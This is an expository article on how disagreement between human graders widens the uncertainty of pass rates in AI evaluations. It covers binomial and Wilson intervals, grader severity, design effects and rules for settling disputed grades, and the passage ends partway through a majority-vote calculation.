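# Human grader disagreement and the uncertainty of pass rates in AI evaluations

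## Pass rates, binomial intervals and human grades

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, a person or a program grades each response (one output of the model to one question or task), and the evaluator summarizes the grades in a number. When each grade is either pass or fail, that number is usually the pass rate, the share of graded responses that passed. Careful evaluators also report a margin of error, most often a 95% confidence interval computed from the number of responses that passed and the total number graded, which is called a binomial interval. This interval accounts for chance variation in the sample of responses but not for who graded them, even though two competent people can give the same response different grades.

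### Why people do the grading

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer against a key or run a model's code against a set of tests, but much of the work that evaluators now care about can't be checked this way. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. Graders had to open the files, read the client's brief and compare the work with a paid professional's. The team concluded that automated systems could not yet do this and used human graders throughout. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also hired experts from 44 occupations to grade work products from their own occupations. The experts often weighed structure, style and formatting as well as correctness, and each comparison took them over an hour on average.

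Laboratory protocols are another case, because a written protocol can be sound in several ways and can fail through one missing step. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, describes expert grading as "often the most credible way of grading test performance on complicated tasks", but also as slow and expensive. For this reason, some evaluators use an automated grader (a model that marks responses) instead. The one in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) scores free-text answers about protocols one criterion at a time.

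Whoever grades needs a rubric, a written rule for what to look for and how to score it, to turn a judgement into a pass or a fail. Some rubrics add up points. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), an evaluation of a robotic biologist, uses one with five criteria worth 100 points in total, and domain experts confirm the final scores. Under one criterion, a defect lowers the score by 1, 2 or 4 points. To get a pass rate from such scores, an evaluator would have to choose a pass mark, and whether a response near that mark passed could depend on how serious an expert thought a single defect was.

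Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy every element and still fall below professional standards. Their graders instead choose one of three verdicts: worse than the human professional's work and unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good as that work and acceptable, or better. The last two count as a pass. Either method reduces a good deal of judgement to a single yes or no before any statistics are calculated.

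### From grades to an interval

Suppose a model answers 200 open-ended questions once each, and 120 of the responses pass. The pass rate is 60%.

The simplest description of such data treats each response as a Bernoulli trial: an event with two outcomes, which comes out as 1 (pass) with probability $p$ and as 0 (fail) with probability $1-p$. The average outcome over many trials is $p$. The variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance from that average. A pass lies $1-p$ away from it and a fail lies $p$ away, so

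$$\text{Var} = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If the $n$ responses are independent, their variances add, and the number of passes has variance $np(1-p)$. The pass rate is that number divided by $n$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average over repetitions of the study:

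$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed rate, $\hat p$, in its place. In the example, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 200} \approx 0.035$, or 3.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. The best-known procedure rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve, with about 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The resulting Wald interval is

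$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which here runs from 53.2% to 66.8%.

The Wald interval has a weak spot. It takes its standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that lands by luck near 0% or 100% also produces a standard error that is too small. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by asking which values of $p$ are compatible with the data. It keeps every $p$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that $p$ and not at $\hat p$. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $z = 1.96$:

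$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 120 passes in 200 responses, the Wilson interval runs from 53.1% to 66.5%. With this many responses and a pass rate near 50%, the two formulas give nearly the same interval.

### Error bars in AI evaluation

For a long time, most evaluation results were reported without intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed calculating them with methods from the statistics of experiments. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The test score is then an estimate of the score over that population, and it has a standard error.

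Miller made five recommendations. Evaluators should report a standard error with every score, using the central limit theorem; for pass-or-fail scores, his formula is the binomial one above. They should use clustered standard errors when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, to account for similarity within each group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. They should reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question or by using the model's probabilities for the possible answers. They should compare two models question by question. They should also calculate in advance how many questions they need. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

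Patwardhan and colleagues report that human grading takes an hour or more per comparison, so a thousand grades would take at least a thousand hours of expert time. Tests of this kind are small because grading takes so long. The set of tasks on which they used expert graders has 220.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the Wald interval can give absurd results on small tests. If a model passes all 20 questions of a test, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%. With 19 passes out of 20, the Wald interval extends to 105%. They found both collapsed intervals and intervals that went past the possible range on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

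Bowyer and colleagues also measured how often the intervals contain the true pass probability. For each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), they drew 100 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests from each. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They call the pattern a "fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points, though the smaller tests did worse. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every pass probability is equally likely and updates on the data. They recommend either, and an evaluator with a few hundred human-graded responses has little reason to use anything else, since the Wilson interval takes no extra work and gives sensible results when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

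*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post reviewing this research for the ICLR machine-learning conference, finds that the field has adopted such methods unevenly and lacks a cohesive statistical framework.

### What the binomial formula assumes

The Wald and Wilson intervals rest on the same assumptions, including independence, so switching from one to the other does not correct for a wrong assumption. The derivation above used independence to add the variances. If one response passing makes another more likely to pass, the true spread is larger than the formula gives.

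*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much more a score can vary when test problems are related. It used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which many are variants of the same template. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 different templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary intervals stayed about as wide because the number of problems was the same, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Software graded all the answers, so the whole effect came from the problems, but a shared grader can also link responses.

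The formula also gives every response the same probability of passing, which looks plainly false, since some questions are harder than others. This assumption turns out to be fairly harmless. Miller splits the score on question $i$ into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over endless attempts and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. The variance of the overall score is then

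$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n},$$

with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of $\epsilon_i$. The first term is the luck of which questions came up and the second is the luck of the answers. Suppose difficulty is spread evenly, so that $x_i$ takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The terms come to 1/12 and 1/6, which add up to 1/4, exactly the $p(1-p)$ of the binomial formula at $p = 0.5$. So if the questions really are a random draw, the formula already includes their differences in difficulty. If the evaluator cares only about these particular questions, the first term drops out and the binomial interval is somewhat too wide.

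The formula also assumes that the grades are correct, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a response graded 1 should have been graded 0. Collecting more responses doesn't fix this. With 20,000 responses and a 60% pass rate, the standard error would be about a third of a percentage point, but if the grader was too generous throughout, the narrow interval would be centered on too high a pass rate.

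Neither paper deals with this. Miller includes terms for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, but none for graders. Bowyer and colleagues simulate passes and fails directly from the true pass probability, with no grading step. This simplification is reasonable for the tests they mostly discuss, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks, because a fixed answer or a test program leaves little room for opinion. It is much less reasonable for a protocol or an architect's drawing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on consistency in AI evaluation, lists disagreement between annotators among the sources of variability and warns that adding items does not help if the disagreement is the problem.

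That warning needs some qualifying, because graders differ in more than one way. Grading noise, meaning disagreement specific to one grader and one response, behaves much like the luck in $\epsilon_i$ and averages out over many responses. Severity, a grader's stable tendency to pass fewer or more responses than other graders, shifts all of that grader's marks in the same direction.

### The example with its graders

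Suppose two graders, A and B, mark the 200 responses in the invented evaluation, which had a pass rate of 60%. In the first version, called split grading, each grader marks a different 100 responses.

| Version one | Responses graded | Passed | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader A | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| Grader B | the other 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Together | 200 | 120 | 60% |

In version two, A and B each mark all 200 responses, which is called crossed grading. Every response has two grades, with four possible combinations.

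| Version two | B passes | B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 102 | 30 | 132 |
| A fails | 6 | 62 | 68 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

Grader A again passes 66% and grader B 54%, for the same average of 60%. Only version two has the paired grades needed to compute chance-corrected agreement, which is the agreement beyond what the graders' overall pass rates would produce by chance. The binomial formula uses only the pass rate and the number of responses, so with 60% and 200 it gives an interval of about 53% to 67% in both versions.

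## Which parts of grader disagreement the binomial interval leaves out

The interval of 53% to 67% covers some of the disagreement between graders A and B, because the binomial formula already includes disagreement that varies at random from one response to the next. The interval leaves out anything that shifts many grades in the same direction, such as the severity of a grader who marks a hundred responses.

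### Taking a grade apart

An evaluator draws a few graders and a few questions from a large pool of suitable graders and a large pool of questions. The overall mean is the share of passes there would be if every grader in the pool marked a response to every question. A single grade can differ from that mean because of the response effect, which means the response is better or worse than most, so an unusually large or small share of graders would pass it. The grader's severity can also shift the grade. The remaining difference is grading noise, as when a lenient grader fails a good response over a detail that no other grader minded.

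The variance of response effects is large when graders mostly agree on which responses are good, and close to zero when every response is equally debatable. The variance of severity is large when some graders pass far more responses than others. The variance of noise is large when two graders pass the same number of responses but disagree about which ones should pass.

Graders A and B differ in both severity and noise. In the crossed version, they gave different grades to 36 of the 200 responses. A alone passed 30 of these and B alone passed 6. Two equally severe graders would have split them roughly 18 and 18. B's six passes offset six of A's, so those 12 disagreements don't affect the gap between the two pass rates. The other 24 responses, which only A passed, account for the whole 12-point gap between A's pass rate of 66% and B's of 54%.

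In symbols, the grade that grader $j$ gives to response $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = p + a_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where $p$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ the response effect, $b_j$ the grader's severity (positive for a lenient grader) and $e_{ij}$ the noise. Each effect averages zero over the pools and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variances add:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sigma_a^2 + s^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of severity, the typical distance between one grader's long-run pass rate and the average grader's.

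This way of splitting a score comes from generalizability theory, a theory of measurement error developed in psychology and education. Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date it to a 1972 monograph by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues, who did most of the work in the 1960s. Classical test theory had put all error into one term. Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory* that generalizability theory gives each source of error its own variance, because a score depends on the test form, occasion and tester a person happened to get.

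Brennan (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial first published in 1992, works through an invented writing test in which raters mark essays on several prompts. The variance between raters is 0.02, which he reads as differences in average stringency, and the variance between prompts is 0.06. He divides each variance by the number of raters or prompts to get its contribution to the error in a student's average score. Two raters contribute 0.01 and three prompts contribute 0.02. The raters' 0.01 can be reduced only by adding raters, not by adding prompts.

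Brennan's test is meant to measure differences between students, but differences between a model's responses are a source of error in its pass rate, because a different sample of questions would have produced different responses.

The evaluator also has to decide who belongs in the grader pool. Brennan's investigator might accept college instructors with doctorates in English while a colleague wants high-school teachers, and a value of $s$ from one pool may not hold for the other. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a supplement to a Council of Europe manual on language examinations, adds that an investigator can treat the conditions of a measurement as fixed or as random. If the evaluator only wants to know what share of responses A and B would pass, the graders are fixed and their severity isn't an error. But readers usually take a 60% pass rate as a fact about the model, and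 the graders should then be treated as random, because A and B are only two of the many who could have done the job.

### What the formula already covers

A single grade, like any Bernoulli trial, has variance $p(1-p)$. This depends on the mean and on nothing else about the responses or graders, which means that

$$\sigma_a^2 + s^2 + \sigma_e^2 = p(1-p).$$

If noise goes up while the mean stays put, another component has to go down by the same amount.

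In one extreme case, every grader would pass the same 60% of the responses and fail the other 40%, so there is no noise. At the other extreme, every response is borderline and has a 60% chance of passing with whichever grader sees it, so all the variance is noise. The variance of a grade is 0.24 in both cases. If the evaluator independently draws a new grader for each of the 200 responses, the grades are independent and the standard error is 3.5 points in both cases.

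Adding an allowance for random noise to this standard error would count the noise twice. If a new grader scores each response, the formula also covers differences in grader severity, because a lenient grader affects only one grade and the next grader is as likely to be strict.

### When one grader marks many responses

Few evaluators hire 200 graders. In the split version of the example, A marks 100 responses, and all 100 grades contain A's severity.

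To see what this does to the pass rate, let $G$ graders each mark $n/G$ responses, dealt out at random. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, where a covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Each grade has variance $p(1-p)$. Grades from different graders on different responses have nothing in common, so their covariance is zero. Two grades from the same grader share $b_j$, so their covariance is $s^2$. Each of the $n$ grades has $n/G - 1$ others from the same grader, which makes $n(n/G - 1)$ such pairs if each pair counts once in each order. Dividing everything by $n^2$, as in the binomial formula, gives

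$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + s^2\left(\frac{1}{G} - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With as many graders as responses, the severity term is zero and the binomial formula returns. Taking the binomial variance out as a common factor gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 + \left(\frac{n}{G} - 1\right) r\right], \qquad r = \frac{s^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which shared graders multiply the binomial variance. The quantity $r$ is the correlation between two grades from the same grader, which equals the share of a grade's variance that comes from severity.

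Suppose $s$ is 8 points in the invented evaluation. Two randomly drawn graders would then typically differ by $8\sqrt{2} \approx 11$ points, close to the 12 points between A and B. With $p = 0.6$, $r$ is $0.0064/0.24 \approx 0.027$, so the design effect for two graders with 100 responses each is $1 + 99 \times 0.027 \approx 3.6$. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which raises it from 3.5 points to 6.6 and makes the interval nearly twice as wide.

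| Graders | Responses each | Design effect | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 55 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 87 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 122 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 161 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 200 |

The effective sample size is $n$ divided by the design effect. With two graders, the 200 responses give no more precision than 55 responses would if each had its own grader.

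Severity accounts for under 3% of the variance of a grade but can still add this much uncertainty to the pass rate, and the crossed data help to explain why. A and B passed the same 102 responses, or 51%. If their grades of the same response had been unrelated, they would both have passed about $0.66 \times 0.54 = 35.6\%$, the product of their pass rates. The difference, 0.154, is the covariance between two grades of one response, and in this model only the response effect can produce it. Response effects therefore account for about 0.154 of the total variance of 0.24, severity for 0.006 and noise for the remaining 0.08. Brennan's rule of division then gives the contribution of each to the variance of the pass rate.

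| Component | Share of one grade's variance | Divided by | Share of the pass rate's variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response effects | 64% | 200 responses | 18% |
| Severity | 3% | 2 graders | 73% |
| Grading noise | 33% | 200 responses | 9% |

When two graders compare their marks, noise is much easier to see than severity, but it averages out over 200 responses and severity over only two graders.

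The formula assumes equal workloads. If A marked 150 responses and B only 50, A's severity would count for more and the standard error would rise to 7.2 points. The formula also treats $s$ as a fixed number of percentage points, although the same graders would probably have a smaller $s$ on a test that the model nearly always passes. No grader can pass 8 points more than average when the average is 95%. Stanford AIMS Lab instead adds the effects on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where no sum can push a probability past 0 or 1. On that scale, the leniency that raises a pass rate from 60% to 68% would raise one of 95% to only about 96.4%. With two graders and 200 responses, the design effect would be roughly 1.6 at 95%, compared with 3.6 at 60%.

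### The floor set by few graders

As $n$ grows, both terms with $n$ in the denominator approach zero, leaving $s^2/G$. The standard error therefore can't fall below $s/\sqrt{G}$, which for two graders is $8/\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points. If A and B marked 2,000 responses, the standard error would be 5.8 points, less than a point better than with 200. The binomial formula would give 1.1 points, so an evaluator who relied on it would report a very narrow interval. Eight graders marking the original 200 responses would reduce the standard error to 4.4 points, below the minimum for two graders. Crossed grading has the same minimum, because it adds grades to each response without adding graders.

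With one grader, the data can't even reveal that there is a problem. If A marked everything and passed 66%, A might be an average grader of a model that deserves 66%, or a grader 8 points too lenient with a model that deserves 58%. Only $p + b_A$ appears in the data, so an evaluator has to take $s$ from somewhere else or leave the severity out and admit it. Two graders in a split design at least produce two pass rates to compare. Even so, two equally severe graders with 100 different responses each would typically differ by about 7 points by luck, which makes the 12-point gap weak evidence on its own. (How to estimate $s$ from such data comes up under the fuller interval.)

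A gap between graders also means little if responses weren't assigned to them at random. *The anchoring method*, an article on survey interviewers published by Statistics Canada, warns that interviewers can appear to have extreme effects that are actually due to the areas where they work. Its method adjusts for this with variables that an interviewer is unlikely to affect, such as a respondent's age, but the article says that no such adjustment replaces random assignment. If A had received the easier questions, that could explain the entire 12-point gap.

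Using only one grader is less of a problem when comparing two models. Generalizability theory separates absolute decisions, which depend on the score itself, from relative ones, which depend only on who scored higher. Shavelson and Webb show that an error that is the same for everyone affects absolute decisions but not relative ones. In Brennan's writing test, the standard error is 0.35 for an absolute interpretation and 0.30 for a relative one. A pass rate reported on its own is an absolute figure, so the grader's severity affects it in full. If A grades two models and is equally lenient with both, the difference between their pass rates is unaffected. But A may favour one model's style, and that error would not cancel.

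### Evidence from surveys and from AI evaluation

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the design-effect formula in 1965 for surveys that interview many people in each of a few places. People in one neighbourhood resemble each other, so 20 interviews there give less information than 20 spread over a country. Miller's clustered standard errors apply the same idea to test questions about the same passage.

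The formula also applies to people who share an interviewer. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, report that in telephone surveys the correlation $r$ due to interviewers averages 0.01 and seldom exceeds 0.1. Even the average value matters when workloads are heavy, giving a design effect of 1.69 at 70 interviews per interviewer. For a pass rate of 60%, an $r$ of 0.01 corresponds to a severity of about 5 points and an $r$ of 0.1 to about 15. The 8 points in the example fall between the two.

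Schnell and Kreuter designed their own German survey about fear of crime to separate the interviewer's influence from the neighbourhood's. For most questions, the interviewer accounted for more of the similarity between answers than the neighbourhood did, even though fear of crime ought to depend heavily on where people live. They attributed this to questions on which respondents had no settled view, which left the interviewer room to interpret. *Accounting for clustering for self-reported outcomes in the design and analysis* found a similar result for a yes-or-no outcome in an epilepsy survey in Nairobi, where estimated prevalence varied significantly with the interviewer who had done the screening.

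Severity can also be negligible. Verhelst reports results from PISA, the international school assessment, in which four raters marked 15 reading items for 48 to 72 students in each of five countries. Overall differences in leniency accounted for at most 0.02% of the variance, which would mean a design effect of about 1.02 with 100 responses per grader. He attributes much of this to careful marking rules and checks that raters followed them. But the items asked students to retrieve information from a text, and marking those answers takes far less judgment than grading a freelance project or a laboratory protocol. I expect severity in most expert-graded AI evaluations to be well above the PISA figure, and an evaluator shouldn't assume it is negligible without data.

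Methods for AI evaluation have mostly treated the grades of different responses as independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tracking who gave each rating. They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its answers altered at random, and looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell them apart reliably. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. On a measure of accuracy, 500 ratings were enough when the resampling ignored which raters had marked which batch, but 2,500 were needed when it kept the batches and their raters together.

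The fivefold increase is approximate, since they tried only a few fixed budgets, and on some other measures the number only doubled. A second dataset, in which 123 raters each labelled all 350 conversations for safety, gives a similar result. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy (the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when the analysis accounted for which ratings came from the same person. These results compare simulated models and are not intervals for a pass rate, but they have the same cause as in the formula, which is that ratings from the same person carry less information than ratings from different people.

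### Shared errors and drift

Adding graders reduces the effect of severity, because strict and lenient graders offset each other, but it doesn't reduce an error that every grader makes. Suppose that ten of the 120 passing responses contain a mistake that nobody in the pool would notice. The correct pass rate is 55%, but the overall mean $p$ is 60%, and a study with a thousand graders would estimate that 60% very precisely. Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the error either, since the graders all agree on those ten responses. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that an analysis of reliability doesn't detect systematic bias.

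Graders often have the same training, rubric and blind spots, so they may make the same errors. In *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier simulations for treating raters as independent. They argue that the behavior of raters who work on the same patients tends to be correlated, and that the strength of the correlation may depend on training or on special features of the cases. Training graders together could therefore raise their agreement without making their grades more accurate.

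Grading errors can shift the average pass rate even when graders are equally likely to misgrade a pass or a fail. If graders flip one grade in ten at random, a correct pass rate of 80% becomes 74% on average, because there are more passes to flip than fails. The binomial interval correctly describes the chance variation around 74%, but it doesn't account for the shift from 80%. A formula for correcting pass rates can undo this shift.

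Drift is a change in a grader's standard over time. A grader may become stricter after seeing several excellent responses, or more lenient at the end of a long day. All the grades from one session then move together, in the same way that grades from one grader do. In the terms of generalizability theory, the occasion becomes another source of variance beside the grader. If each session shifts a grader's pass rate by a random amount with standard deviation $d$, and there are $S$ equal sessions in all, the variance of the pass rate gains a further term,

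$$d^2\left(\frac{1}{S} - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With $d$ at 5 points and each of the two graders working in a single session, the standard error rises from 6.6 points to 7.5. Spreading the same work over four sessions per grader lowers it to 6.8. This assumes that the shifts are independent. If all the graders relax their standards as a project goes on, more sessions won't average the change away, and a model graded in the last week will look better than an equally good one graded in the first.

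### Regrading is not the same as sampling again

If A marks a response twice, the two grades may differ. This within-grader inconsistency is one part of the grading noise $e_{ij}$. The other part is an opinion of the response that A would hold both times, such as a dislike of a method that other graders accept. Verhelst points out that with only one grade from each grader for each response, an analysis can estimate only the sum of the two parts. Separating them requires a second grade from the same grader. The separation doesn't affect the standard error of a pass rate from split grading, because $p(1-p)$ already includes both parts.

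Regrading can still make a pass rate look more precise than it is. Suppose A and B regrade their 200 responses without seeing their earlier marks and change 16 grades. Most of the changes cancel, and the net change is typically about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ responses, or 2 points. That change reflects only the graders' inconsistency, because the questions, the model's answers and the graders stayed the same. With the variances from the example, repeating the study in other ways would produce much larger changes.

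| What the evaluator repeats | Typical change in the pass rate (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The same graders mark the same responses again | 2.0 |
| The same graders mark 200 new responses | 4.8 |
| Two new graders mark the same responses | 8.5 |
| Two new graders mark 200 new responses | 9.3 |

Each figure is the standard deviation of the difference between the original pass rate and the repeated one. The last figure is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard error of 6.6 points, because each study has its own error.

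Verhelst illustrates the difference with a music competition. Usually each musician plays a piece once for the whole jury, so if the performance happens to go badly, every juror marks it down. The jurors' scores agree partly because they all heard the same performance. In principle, each musician could play the piece separately for each juror, and the chance variations in performance would then be independent. Both designs produce tables of scores with the same layout, but the variances in them mean different things.

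He doubts that anyone would run the second competition in education. Running it with an AI model is easy, because an evaluator can have the model answer the same question again for each grader. This averages out some of the random variation in the answers. But it is a poor way to study the graders, because they would disagree partly because they had read different answers.

Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke separately with 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interview material for psychiatric impairment. On the anxiety scale, the variance from raters scoring particular survivors differently was only 0.27. The corresponding variance for interviewers was 1.82, almost as large as the variance between survivors, which was 1.84. A researcher who had only asked a second rater to score the same interviews would have seen fairly consistent scores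 and missed most of the uncertainty, which came from differences in what each interview brought out.

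## Deciding what counts as a pass and how disputes are settled

The standard error of 6.6 points treats graders A and B as two of the many people who could have marked the responses. This suits one of at least four meanings of "60% passed". Which part of the graders' disagreement counts as error depends on the meaning used.

### Four quantities a pass rate can estimate

The narrowest quantity is the share of responses that A and B would pass. Suppose A and B are the two reviewers who sign off on every document at a company, and the company wants to know what share of a model's drafts they would pass. A's leniency is then part of what the company wants to measure. The uncertainty comes from which questions came up, how the model answered them on this occasion and how consistently A and B grade. In the split version of the example, the standard error for this quantity is about 3.4 points, so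 the binomial interval is about right.

The 6.6 points apply to a broader quantity, the share that an average grader from a wider pool would pass.

An evaluator may instead want to know what share of responses a majority of a reference panel would pass. The reference panel is the group of graders whose settled judgement the evaluator takes as correct. The main uncertainties are how much stricter or more lenient A and B are than the panel, and whether a different panel would have reached the same verdicts. The majority's pass rate can differ from the average grader's even when everyone comes from the same pool. If every response is borderline and 60% of graders would pass it, a majority of three randomly drawn graders would pass 64.8% of responses, and a majority of a very large panel would pass nearly all of them.

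The last quantity is the share of responses that meet a standard independent of any grader, such as whether a laboratory protocol works when someone runs it. Under such a standard, either A or B must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their 36 disagreements in the crossed version therefore mean that at least 36 of their 400 grades, or 9%, are wrong, before counting the mistakes they share. Those shared mistakes are the main worry for this quantity, and they can only be found with an outside check, such as running the protocol.

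### Error, or a difference in standards

Some disagreement is plainly the result of graders making mistakes on a question that has a right answer. They get tired, skip a line or lack a piece of knowledge. The best evidence of such mistakes is disagreement that goes away when someone supplies what was missing. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes such cases from the audit of its test, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had overlooked and that was essential for confirming that an answer was valid. Where disagreement comes from mistakes, better rubrics, more time and more graders should all bring the grades closer to the truth.

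The opposing view is that experts can agree on every fact about a response and still weigh those facts differently. One biologist might fail a protocol for omitting a safety note, while another passes it because she thinks any trained reader would already know the precaution. More information wouldn't change either grade, and neither biologist has made a mistake.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this second view. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then rated every response alone, without knowing which model had written it, on eight five-point scales, including potential harm, empathy and clarity about an AI's limits. Afterwards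 the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had reached their ratings.

Agreement was poor, with a pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater of 0.269 and a range of 0.087 to 0.295 on individual scales. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It can also be low because the responses hardly differ in quality, so the gaps between the raters' averages are stronger evidence that they applied different standards. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19 and psychiatrist C averaged 3.64. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, the gap was 1.69 points, and C rated 332 of the 360 responses a 2.

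The interviews suggest that the graders disagreed because they applied different standards. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether a response would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and C put most weight on the user's cultural and social context.

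Graders also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues found a mean absolute deviation of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26) but small on a five-point scale. In their abstract, they rank suicide and self-harm first for disagreement, but disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

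The study has other limits. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession, and each rated every response only once, so the researchers couldn't separate a rater's own inconsistency from differences between raters. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the raters may have given tidier reasons than they had at the time. The researchers also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, yet they interpret C's high scores for harm, 4.73 and 4.78, as a sign that C saw more harm than the others. If 5 was also the best score for harm, C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but not about harm, which weakens the claim that C applied one demanding philosophy throughout.

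The boundaries result holds up better, because a rater who gives the same score 92% of the time isn't grading at random. An evaluator could respond by adding a rule to the rubric that a response passes only if it states that it comes from an AI, though the researchers are suspicious of this remedy. A and C would probably then agree on most cases, but that wouldn't prove C right. The evaluator should present the rule as a choice about what the evaluation measures.

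In the running example, A alone passed 30 responses and B alone passed 6. These counts fit both views, since B may have a higher standard or may have spotted mistakes that A missed. To tell which, the evaluator would have to ask both graders for their reasons, then show each what the other noticed and see which grades change.

### What each rule does to the 36 disputed responses

An evaluator who needs one pass rate still has to decide how to treat the disputed responses. A and B both passed 102 of the 200 responses, both failed 62, and disagreed on the other 36.

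| Rule | Treatment of the 36 disputed responses | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both graders must pass a response | All fail | 51% |
| One pass is enough | All pass | 69% |
| Average the two grades | Each counts as half a pass | 60% |
| Exclude disputed responses | None counts, leaving 164 | 62% |
| Discussion, a third grader or a senior adjudicator | Some pass | 51% to 69% |

The first two rules give Wilson intervals of 44% to 58% and 62% to 75%, which don't overlap even though the model, responses and grades are the same.

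Averaging suits an evaluator who wants the average grader's pass rate, because the average of many pass-or-fail grades is the share of graders who would pass the response. Jafari and colleagues object that an average may match no expert's actual judgement. That is a serious problem if a developer trains a model on the averages, since a 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another become a 3 that neither gave. It matters less for a pass rate, which describes a set of responses and doesn't need to match any grader's verdict on a single response.

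A majority vote needs a third grader, and the case for it is strongest when disagreement is error. Suppose each of three graders is right about 90% of responses and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.$$

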